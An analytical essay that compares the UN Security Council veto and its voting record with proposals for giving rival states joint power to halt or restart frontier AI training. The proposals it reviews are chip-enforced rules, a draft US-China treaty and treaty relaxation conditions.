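# The UN Security Council Veto as a Precedent for Shared Authority to Halt AI

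## The Security Council veto and its record

The Security Council is the United Nations organ with the main responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any permanent member can defeat a substantive resolution by voting against it, even if all the other members support it. The five have held this power, known as the veto, for eight decades, often while they were open rivals.

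Some proposals for governing advanced AI would put rival powers in a comparable position. The powers would jointly decide when work on frontier AI, the most capable systems under development at a given time, must stop and when it may restart. Such an arrangement raises the questions of who must agree to stop, who must agree to restart, and what happens if they disagree. The Council's history is most useful on the last question because it shows how a voting rule works among rivals, whether or not the Council itself would ever have a part in controlling AI.

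### How the Council votes

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, quoted in Al Jazeera's *Veto power at the UN Security Council* (2012), a decision needs nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes" of the five permanent members. The Charter never uses the term "veto", but a draft resolution fails if any permanent member votes against it. A draft can also fail without a veto if seven of the fifteen members withhold their support. Before 1966 the Council had eleven members and the threshold was seven votes, according to the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015).

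"Concurring" might suggest that all five have to vote yes. In practice the Council adopts resolutions on which a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted that practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. A permanent member that dislikes a text can therefore let it pass without endorsing it. (Article 27(3) also obliges a party to a dispute to abstain in certain votes, a duty that members now rarely observe.)

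Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members, and the veto does not apply to them. If members disagree about whether a draft is procedural, the Council may vote on that "preliminary question", and the veto applies to that vote. On 24 May 1948 the Soviet Union used the veto twice on one draft about Czechoslovakia, first to settle that the draft was substantive and then to defeat it. This account comes from a footnote in *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) on SCProcedure, the website where Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws update their handbook of Council procedure.

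The veto matters most under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets the Council impose sanctions or authorise force in response to threats to the peace. The Council's decisions under that chapter bind every UN member, including those that had no vote. During the Cold War it created only two sanctions regimes, against Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.

### The default

A veto's effect depends on the default, which is what happens if the Council adopts no decision. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Eleven members voted for the draft and three abstained. The Council had no measure against the invasion in place, so the default was inaction, and the invasion continued.

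The default can also be that an existing measure continues. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US draft that would have extended the mandate of a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. The panel's mandate had an end date and needed renewal, but in the British view the sanctions did not. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) quotes the UK ambassador as saying that they remained fully in force and bound every member state. If she is right, only a new Council decision can lift the sanctions, and Britain, France and the United States could each keep them in force by vetoing that decision.

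Russia and China reject the British view and hold that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal reached its termination date. The members disagree about what the default is, and the voting rule gives them no way to settle the question.

The same ambiguity could arise with AI. If all holders of the switch must agree, any one of them can keep training going when the vote is on halting it, or keep it stopped when the vote is on restarting it. A proposal that specifies the holders and their votes, but not whether training runs by default, leaves open who benefits from a deadlock.

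### Where the rule came from

The five-member veto replaced the unanimity rule of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, under which any member of the League's Council could block action. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent organisation Security Council Report, traces the change to the Yalta Conference in February 1945. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed there that only the permanent members of the new Security Council should have a veto, and only on substantive matters, an arrangement that became known as the Yalta formula.

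The formula was among the most contested subjects at the San Francisco Conference later that year, where governments negotiated the Charter. Some states argued that it violated the sovereign equality of nations. Some also warned that naming the permanent members in the Charter would make it hard for the organisation to adapt as power shifted. Several fought to keep the veto out of the peaceful settlement of disputes, where no member would be risking its soldiers. They lost on each point because the major powers had made the veto a condition of joining. Tom Connally, a senator on the US delegation, tore up his copy of the draft after telling opponents that they could go home and report defeating the veto, but would also have to report tearing up the Charter.

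The warning about rigidity has held up well. Under Article 108, an amendment to the Charter needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members. With 193 member states, that means 129 ratifications, which must include those of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each permanent member can therefore block the removal of its own veto. The five did consent to enlarging the Council from eleven members to fifteen, but that change left their own power intact. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments promised to intensify their efforts to reach agreement on the veto's future. Security Council Report nevertheless expects the veto to stay in its current form for the foreseeable future.

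### The record to the end of 2025

From 1946 to the end of 2025, permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments, by Security Council Report's count. There are more vetoes than drafts because two or three members sometimes vetoed the same text. The Soviet Union and Russia account for 155, the United States for 94, the United Kingdom for 30, China for 21 and France for 18. Two more, cast in private votes on the choice of a Secretary-General in 1953 and 1996, belong to the total but not to any country's official score. The running tallies in SCProcedure's list allow a breakdown by period:

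| Period | Proposals blocked | Vetoes | USSR/Russia | US | UK | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 193 | 233 | 114 | 67 | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| 1990–2014 | 30 | 36 | 11 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2015–2024 | 37 | 47 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 264 | 320 | 155 | 94 | 30 | 18 | 21 |

The Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946, on a draft about the withdrawal of foreign troops from Lebanon and Syria, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* records. For the next two decades, while the General Assembly leaned towards the West, it was by far the heaviest user of the veto. Many of its vetoes, 51 by the count in SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), kept new states out of the UN. Security Council Report gives 37, out of 96 Soviet vetoes in the whole Cold War, but the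 list it draws on numbers the Soviet veto of February 1984 as the 114th. An early veto more relevant to AI came on 22 June 1948, when the Soviet Union blocked a resolution on the international control of atomic energy that nine of the eleven members supported.

The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970. By then, decolonisation had changed the majority in the General Assembly. Since that date the United States has used the veto more than any other member, most often to block decisions it considered harmful to Israel. Britain vetoed seven draft resolutions on Southern Rhodesia. Britain, France and the United States together blocked ten on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, when all three had strong economic ties with South Africa. Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the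 US invasion of Panama.

After the Cold War the veto nearly fell out of use. Vetoes blocked only ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. The rate then rose, most steeply after 2015. Vetoes defeated a little over one draft a year from 1990 to 2014 and nearly four a year from 2015 to 2024. They defeated seven in 2024, the most since 1986. The 2015–2024 average is still slightly below the Cold War average of more than four a year, so the recent period looks more like a return to the system's usual condition among hostile powers than a breakdown.

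Two conflicts account for most of the revival. Of the 58 draft resolutions on peace and security that members vetoed between 2000 and September 2025, 19 concerned the Middle East, including the Palestinian question, and 18 concerned Syria, according to SCProcedure's *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (2025). China cast very few vetoes before 2007 and has cast every one since then together with Russia.

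The Council had adopted 2,815 resolutions by 30 January 2026, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2024), which the library keeps up to date. That is more than ten for every proposal that a veto blocked. The permanent members agree, or at least acquiesce, far more often than their public quarrels suggest. But the ratio is a poor guide to how they would behave over a halt to AI, because a routine renewal of a mission's mandate counts as much as a decision on a war.

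### The vetoes of 2026

Vetoes blocked three more drafts by the end of October 2026. On 7 April Russia and China vetoed a text on the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's ambassador called the text an attempt to punish the victim, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026). In September they also vetoed a draft on the Iran sanctions panel. On 30 October Russia alone vetoed a US draft on Western Sahara, which had eleven votes in favour and three abstentions, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*. These five vetoes, three by Russia and two by China, bring the total to 325 vetoes on 267 proposals.

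A separate record, of General Assembly debates, supports the figure, because the Assembly has had to hold a debate after each veto since 2022. It had held 13 by the end of 2025, and allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto* put the number at 15 just before the debate on Western Sahara. That allows for only two debates in between, which would be those on Hormuz and Iran. The check is imperfect, because the Assembly need not hold a separate debate when it is already meeting in emergency session on the same conflict, as it has done on Ukraine and Gaza.

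The Western Sahara votes produced a result that neither side had proposed. A UN mission had been in the territory for 35 years to monitor a ceasefire and help prepare a referendum on its future. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the US draft would have closed the mission in six months, on 30 April 2027, and replaced it with a political mission. Russia blocked that draft. Its own draft, which would have kept the existing mission until 31 October 2027, won only three votes. With both drafts defeated, the mandate expired the next day and the mission ended. Russia's ambassador blamed the members who had opposed his draft.

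### What the counts leave out

People who compile veto statistics count a permanent member's negative vote only if the draft had enough support to pass without it. Their tally therefore omits the US vote against Russia's Western Sahara draft. Newspapers use the term more loosely. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* reported a veto on a text that had four votes in favour, five short of the nine needed. The total also depends on what counts as a separate proposal. SCProcedure counts a vote on the preliminary question separately, so the Czechoslovak draft of 1948 appears twice. It relegates votes on individual paragraphs to footnotes if the whole draft later failed.

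The official count of vetoes leaves out most of those cast in closed votes. An older tally by Global Policy Forum lists 43 vetoes against candidates for Secretary-General, while the official record has two. The statistics also omit permanent members' objections in the 2026 selection, which were made in the informal secret ballots that precede a formal vote. In these ballots, permanent members can mark their opposition on red ballot papers to signal that they are ready to cast a real veto later. After the tenth round, on 30 November, each of the eight candidates faced opposition from at least one permanent member, according to Kommersant's *Совбез ООН зашел в тупик* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the deadlock. The United States and Russia both opposed Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, for opposite reasons. The incumbent's term had a month left, and Kommersant wrote that the UN could enter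 2027 without a Secretary-General.

A larger gap is the hidden veto, in which members withhold or weaken a draft because they expect a negative vote. Vote tallies cannot capture this, so they give only a lower limit on the veto's influence.

The totals also don't measure importance. Global Policy Forum judged that only a minority of vetoes had concerned vital questions of international security. SCProcedure classifies 260 of the 320 attributed vetoes up to April 2026 under peace and security and the other 60 under membership applications. Both can be right, because the peace and security category includes a draft resolution commemorating the Srebrenica genocide as well as drafts on ongoing wars.

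Veto tallies also don't record what happens by default when a resolution fails. Russia's vetoes on Ukraine in February 2022 and on Western Sahara in October 2026 each add one to the total. The Ukraine veto kept the Council from adopting a new measure, whereas a mission that had run since 1991 lost its mandate the day after the Western Sahara veto.

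## Proposals for shared power to stop and restart AI

Researchers have published several designs for agreements under which states would jointly limit frontier AI. Three describe their procedures in enough detail to show what would happen in a deadlock. The first has AI chips enforce rules that several states must sign. The second has a council of the United States and China make the decisions, and the third covers how and when restrictions should end.

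### Rules enforced by the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting each AI chip with a second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove to outsiders what the owner has run on the chip, or block computations that the rules forbid. The technology is still a proposal. Before rival states could rely on it, they would have to agree on a design they all trusted, oversee the factories and keep track of powerful chips that lacked the processor.

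The rules would be part of the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. To change them, states would issue a firmware update, which the chip would accept only if every approver had signed it. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and smaller states could form a bloc to act as one approver. Each approver would sign with a secret key, and the manufacturer would store a matching public key in the chip so that the chip could check the signature.

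Each update would expire after a set time. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example, but suggest about one month for early versions because engineers may need to fix faults quickly. If the owner had not installed a newer update by the expiry date, the chip would lock down or fall back to a baseline, a more restrictive set of rules that still permits small computations. A fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, could extend the current update without changing its content.

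Suppose there are three approvers, A, B and C, and the current rules permit training runs up to a certain size. These rules took effect on 1 January and expire on 1 April. In February new evidence suggests that the largest permitted runs are dangerous, and A proposes halting them. By 10 March all three have signed new rules that ban these runs. As owners install the update, each chip checks the three signatures and replaces the old rules. Any chip that still lacks the update on 1 April locks down, so from that date no working chip in the system will carry out the banned runs. A halt can therefore take up to the full lifetime of a set of rules to reach every chip. Shorter lifetimes would speed it up, but the approvers would have to agree more often.

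Now suppose C refuses to sign. The chips reject the new rules, and training continues under the old ones until they expire on 1 April. If too few approvers extend the old rules, all the chips lock down, including C's, which is a wider stop than the one C blocked. If A and B extend them to avoid a shutdown, the large runs continue for another term, as C wanted.

The outcome depends on how many signatures an extension needs:

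| Signatures needed to extend | Who can keep the current rules in force | Who can make them lapse |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Any approver alone | All three together |
| Two of three | Any two approvers | Any two approvers |
| Three of three | All three together | Any approver alone |

If one signature is enough, C can keep the permissive rules in place indefinitely. If all three must sign, any approver can threaten to shut down everyone's chips unless it gets concessions, which Aarne and Petrie call holding the system hostage. They suggest requiring a majority as one way to prevent this, but two of the three approvers could still join forces against the third. With only two approvers, such as the United States and China, a majority requires both, so the rule would give no protection. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome such leverage if it led to greater safety or a fairer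 sharing of benefits.

A and B could also put pressure on C by threatening not to extend the permissive rules past their expiry date. That threat is credible only if they would rather lose the use of their own chips than let the large runs continue. A country that depended on AI for hospitals, banks or defence would probably agree to extend the rules.

The threat to let chips expire would be easier to carry out if expired chips could still run ordinary AI services but could not develop new frontier models. A lapse would then halt frontier development with few side effects. Aarne and Petrie think this baseline might even make extensions unnecessary, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology. They also doubt that major states would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

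Once training has stopped, however, a single party can prevent a restart. Suppose the current rules impose a halt, A and B want to lift it, and C refuses. If the rules are extended, the halt continues. If they expire, the system moves to a lockdown or the baseline. Frontier training stays off in both cases. Aarne and Petrie point out that when all approvers must agree to a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant one determines how much risk the system accepts. By the same logic, the most cautious one would decide when to lift a restriction.

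They also describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. After a serious incident, states might ban all computations above a moderate size, then add exceptions for work they came to consider safe. This would suit a gradual restart, but if every approver had to sign each exception, any one of them could block it. States also could not tighten the rules again if an exception proved to be a mistake.

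The same study describes an arrangement with the opposite default. Chips could require an operating licence signed by any one of several major states, so a chip would be switched off only if all of them withheld their signatures. Aarne and Petrie present this as a protection against abuse, but it would also prevent any group of states from halting a rival that could license its own chips.

### A technical body under two vetoes

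*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, includes the full text of a draft treaty that would begin by halting large AI training runs. The aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until people can develop it safely. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure the scale of training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about four times as much computation.

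The treaty itself bans training above the limit, so members would not have to vote again to stop it, but they would vote on changes. For this purpose, Article III sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council's initial members are the United States and China. It adopts proposals only by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could admit more states, which would gain the same powers.

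The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council, and either member can refuse.

If, for example, the Director-General lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, training runs between the two figures become illegal for thirty days. The lower limit stays if the United States and China both approve it. If either vetoes it, the limit returns to 10²⁴. A veto can therefore undo a stricter limit, but it cannot allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty already bans.

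Article III gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but it does not make clear whether a member could use that veto to cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are up. It also does not prevent the Director-General from issuing the same change again once it has lapsed. The Council could then recall the Director-General, but if a recall needs consensus, one member could keep an ally in office. A deadlock over appointing a Director-General, like the one over the next UN Secretary-General, could also leave the post empty, with nobody to use the emergency power.

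The previous limit may also become less strict even if the number does not change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the limit would produce a model that had once required nine times as much computation. A country that vetoed a lower limit would therefore let permitted models improve. The draft restricts research into more efficient methods for this reason, although Scher and colleagues accept that this may not stop all such progress.

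Under Article X, the whole Executive Council must also consent to a "challenge inspection" of a site where one country suspects another of cheating. The United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, because the article does not require the suspected country to abstain. To make up for this, the draft relies heavily on the two countries' own intelligence services, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns.

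If the Council cannot agree that a violation has occurred, Article XII of the draft allows a state with credible evidence of a prohibited project to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The state doesn't need permission from the Council, which reviews the action only afterwards. If that review also requires consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. In a dispute between the two, the fallback would be for one to use force against the other.

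A restart would be harder to arrange than a halt. The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for lifting it. Possibilities they mention include a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe, controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. A formal change would need consensus in the Executive Council, so either country could keep the halt in place. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

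A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and after leaving it can still become the target of Protective Actions. For states that want stronger protection against withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would need continuing approval from several countries, but they leave these out of their own draft. The locks are similar to the licences described by Aarne and Petrie.

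### When restrictions should end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines when states should relax a limit on training. The setting is less favourable than in the other two proposals. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on computation, but that no signatory has the technical means to switch off another's chips. States would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

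Finke looked to arms control and environmental treaties for guidance and found none that set criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. The survey covers the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, two treaties on nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the agreements on the ozone layer. The treaties that address ending at all mostly contain expiry dates or rules for withdrawal by individual states.

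Arms control treaties have lapsed, and states have announced their withdrawal from them, without the parties agreeing that the danger was over. New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that succeeded START I, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries extended it shortly before it was due to expire, but Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although that treaty had no end date. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

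Finke then distinguishes seven types of "relaxation condition", events or findings that would allow states to raise the limit. Finke's ratings below cover whether each condition tracks the real level of risk (accuracy), whether states can tell that it has been met (verifiability), and how much freedom it leaves them (sovereignty).

| Type of condition | What would loosen the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
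|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Consent of all parties | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | A set date, with a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events | A state withdraws and gives its reasons | Low | Low | High |
| Progress in preparedness | Safety research or society's defences advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium |
| Later specification | States work out the conditions while the limits apply | Not rated | Not rated | High |
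| Absence of AI incidents | AI already in use causes little harm | Medium | High | Medium |
| Global AI project | States create a joint development project | Medium | High | Low |

Progress in preparedness is the only criterion that rates highly for accuracy, but nobody has found a reliable way to measure it. Finke cites a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

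Some other conditions could implicitly give one state a veto. If restrictions end only when a global AI project exists, and a particular country must take part in that project, that country can prolong the restrictions by staying out. A condition based on the absence of incidents has a similar weakness, because someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

Finke recommends a combination of these approaches. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or to terminate it. A state could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose that period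 partly because the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is around four months. Signatories would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

The recommendation does not specify what happens if the parties agree neither to extend nor to terminate the agreement. Finke writes that it "should end after 5 years", which suggests that the limits would lapse and training could resume at any scale. In that case, a state that wanted to restart could refuse an extension, since extending requires agreement. The UN mission in Western Sahara ended in much the same way.

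If the agreement ends automatically, the parties do not need to agree to terminate it. The option to terminate by agreement makes more sense if the limits continue until the parties decide otherwise. A state that wanted to preserve the halt could then refuse to end it, whereas under automatic expiry, a state that wanted to end the halt could refuse to extend it. The treaty would need one more sentence stating whether the limits continue or end if the parties make no decision.

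The number of signatories makes the gap more serious. NATO's 32 members and China would make 33 states, any of which could block a decision under a unanimity rule. Finke suggests the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase.

An automatic end would also affect behaviour before the deadline. Finke expects that companies that are confident the limits will expire would use the remaining time to prepare for faster development, and that lobbyists would focus on the renewal decision. If the limits continued, a state that wanted to restart could still claim extraordinary events and leave after four months. A veto over the restart would therefore hold back a determined state only briefly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, that state would have to wait a year and give up its large chip clusters.

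### Talks between governments

The Security Council has discussed AI several times, but its debates have not come close to shared power to stop and restart it. The Council first met to discuss AI's risks in 2023, when China warned against letting AI become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it for censorship or repression, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The US Secretary of State chaired another meeting in 2024.

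The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) provides an automatic transcript of a Security Council debate that South Korea presided over on 24 September 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who leads an international report on AI safety, told the Council that states that don't trust each other need agreements they can verify, and that researchers were working on software and hardware to verify them.

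On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Amodei asked for common testing standards, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and international reporting of serious incidents, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported. China's ambassador supported stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. The United States opposed a global regulatory body and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing good practice.

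The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News. A US veto would stop the Council from creating a regulator with binding powers. Neither news report on the September meeting mentions a draft resolution.

The United States and China have made more progress with each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to hold talks by November. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to future systems. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the talks, which are nearly identical except that China uses "AI". The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits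 and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Before a summit in Shenzhen later that month, he said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. Neither government would have a say in whether the other continues training under any of these descriptions, so each would decide for itself whether to stop anything after a warning.

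Bessent said Trump and President Xi Jinping reached one understanding in Shenzhen. They agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but left this out of the written statements issued after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. VOA also quoted Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member, who urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

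The available reports on the US-China talks, the latest from late November 2026, contain no agreed procedure for halting or restarting frontier AI work. The two governments may have discussed one privately, since they kept their understanding on military decisions out of the written record.

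## Vetoes against action on Syria, Ukraine and Gaza

Most of the vetoes on Syria, Ukraine and Gaza produced the simplest form of deadlock, in which a veto blocks a first decision to act and the default is inaction.

The effect of such a veto depends on what the blocked resolution would have done. Some resolutions have legal effect as soon as the Council adopts them, so vetoing one has a definite result. For example, a resolution can give an international court the power to try crimes in a country, or oblige every state to stop selling weapons to its government. A ceasefire demand works only if the armies obey it or someone makes them obey, so vetoing one may make no difference.

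### Syria

The Syrian government began a violent crackdown on protesters in March 2011, and the uprising grew into a civil war. By August 2015 the war had killed more than 250,000 people, according to Security Council Report. Russia, an old ally that sold the government arms and kept a naval facility on the Syrian coast, has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since 2011. China also vetoed ten of them and abstained on the others.

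Three of the 18 drafts condemned the violence and tried to pressure the government. Three more called for ceasefires, and one would have referred the war to the International Criminal Court. The other 11 dealt with chemical weapons or aid crossings, and most of those would have renewed existing arrangements.

The first veto on Syria came on 4 October 2011. France, Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom had proposed a text that condemned the Syrian government's crackdown and gave it 30 days to comply, after which the Council would consider its options, including sanctions. Nine members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. If one of the nine supporters had abstained, the draft would have failed even without a veto.

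Support had grown by 4 February 2012, when thirteen members voted for a draft backing an Arab League plan under which President Bashar al-Assad would hand power to his deputy. Only Russia and China opposed it. Russia said the sponsors wanted regime change and asked too little of the armed opposition. China objected to forcing a vote while members were still divided.

The draft of 19 July 2012 went further by invoking Chapter VII and committing the Council to sanctions if the government did not pull its heavy weapons out of towns within ten days. Eleven members supported it, Russia and China vetoed it, and Pakistan and South Africa abstained. Russia said the text would open the way to sanctions and later to outside military involvement. The draft would also have extended a UN observer mission, which the Council extended the next day in a separate resolution.

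The July draft had the most practical content of the three. The European Union and the United States already had their own sanctions on Syria, but these did not bind Russia. A UN arms embargo would have made Russia's deliveries to the Syrian army illegal. But the Council would have had to vote again to specify the sanctions, and Russia could have vetoed them then.

### The argument from Libya

Russia and China defended their early vetoes by pointing to Libya. On 17 March 2011 the Council had authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians. Ten members voted in favour, and Russia and China abstained along with Brazil, Germany and India. Western and later NATO aircraft then bombed government forces for seven months, until rebels overthrew and killed Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. In October 2011 Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could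 not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience.

The complaint has substance. A British House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians in Libya had drifted into a policy of regime change. Russia and China had allowed a broadly worded resolution to pass and could not withdraw the authorisation afterwards, because Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed any attempt to end it.

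But the argument is strongest against the July 2012 draft on Syria, which invoked Chapter VII, and weaker against the February 2012 draft, which stated that nothing in it authorised the use of force. Russia could answer that one resolution leads to the next, as in Libya, where the Council imposed sanctions three weeks before it authorised force, but that reasoning would make almost any resolution criticising a government too dangerous to adopt.

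Russian and Chinese votes on other countries also suggest that Libya was only part of the explanation. Both had vetoed drafts on Myanmar in January 2007 and Zimbabwe in July 2008, before the Libyan war, arguing that these were internal matters. After Libya, both voted to authorise force in Mali in December 2012 and in eastern Congo in March 2013, where the governments wanted help. They seem to have objected mainly to Council pressure on a government against its will, and Libya probably hardened this existing position.

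### A court and a ceasefire

On 22 May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a French draft that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The draft covered both government forces and their armed opponents. The Council's other thirteen members voted for it, and more than 60 countries co-sponsored it. Syria had not joined the court, so only the Council could give the court jurisdiction over most crimes committed there without the Syrian government's consent.

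Churkin said that the Council's referral of Libya in 2011 had worsened that conflict, and that a referral of Syria would be a pretext for intervention. China argued that the court should respect states' sovereignty and that a referral would make peace talks harder. Russia and China had both voted for the Libyan referral.

This veto kept the court from opening a general investigation into the war. Whether a referral would have led to trials is much less certain. The Council referred the Darfur region of Sudan to the court in 2005, and the judges issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir in 2009. He stayed in office another ten years and visited several countries that declined to arrest him.

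The ceasefire vetoes are harder to assess. On 5 December 2016 Egypt, New Zealand and Spain proposed a seven-day truce in Aleppo, where government forces were closing in on the last rebel districts. Eleven members voted for the draft. Russia, China and Venezuela voted against it, and Angola abstained. Russia said the rebels would use a pause to regroup, and that the Council should wait for the result of Russia's talks with the United States. The government retook the whole city before the end of the month.

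By then Russia was protecting its own military campaign as well as its ally in Syria, where its aircraft had been bombing since September 2015. Two months before the Aleppo truce failed, Russia had vetoed a French and Spanish draft calling for an end to military flights over the city. Eleven members supported that draft, and China abstained.

In February 2018 the Council unanimously demanded a 30-day ceasefire throughout Syria. Russia voted for it after negotiators added exemptions for operations against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and associated groups. Syrian government forces continued their assault on Eastern Ghouta, a besieged area near Damascus, and captured it by mid-April. Even without the veto, the Aleppo resolution would probably have failed in the same way unless Russia had decided to stop its own bombing and restrain the Syrian army. If Russia had been willing to do that, it would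 have had little reason to veto the resolution.

### Ukraine

On Ukraine, Russia vetoed a decision about its own actions. Russian troops took control of Crimea in early 2014, and the authorities they supported scheduled a referendum on joining Russia for 16 March. The day before, the United States put forward a draft resolution declaring that the referendum could have no validity. Thirteen members voted for it, Russia vetoed it and China abstained. Russia argued that Crimea's people had a right to self-determination after what it called an unconstitutional coup in Kyiv. Russia signed a treaty annexing the peninsula on 18 March.

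The vetoed draft of 25 February 2022 would have demanded that Russia withdraw its forces immediately. The sponsors had weakened it to try to win China's support, replacing "condemns" with "deplores" and removing a reference to Chapter VII. China abstained, as did India and the United Arab Emirates. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the text ignored the suffering of people in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russia had backed separatists since 2014.

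On 30 September 2022, President Vladimir Putin signed treaties to annex four more Ukrainian regions. The same day, Russia vetoed a draft resolution from the United States and Albania that rejected the annexations. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Gabon and India abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, claimed that the people of the four regions had made a free choice. He also accused the sponsors of deliberately provoking a veto, arguing that nobody could expect Russia to support a text condemning it.

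None of these three drafts would have imposed sanctions or authorised force. Adopting them would have strengthened the legal and political case against Russia, but very probably would not have made Russian troops leave. On 16 March 2022 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, where no country has a veto, issued a comparable order that Russia suspend its military operations in Ukraine. Russia ignored the order, although it was legally binding.

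The more important loss was mandatory UN sanctions on Russia, which never came to a vote. Many Western countries imposed their own sanctions, but China and India had no obligation to follow and kept buying Russian oil. Only a Chapter VII resolution could have bound them, and there was little point in drafting one because Russia was certain to veto it.

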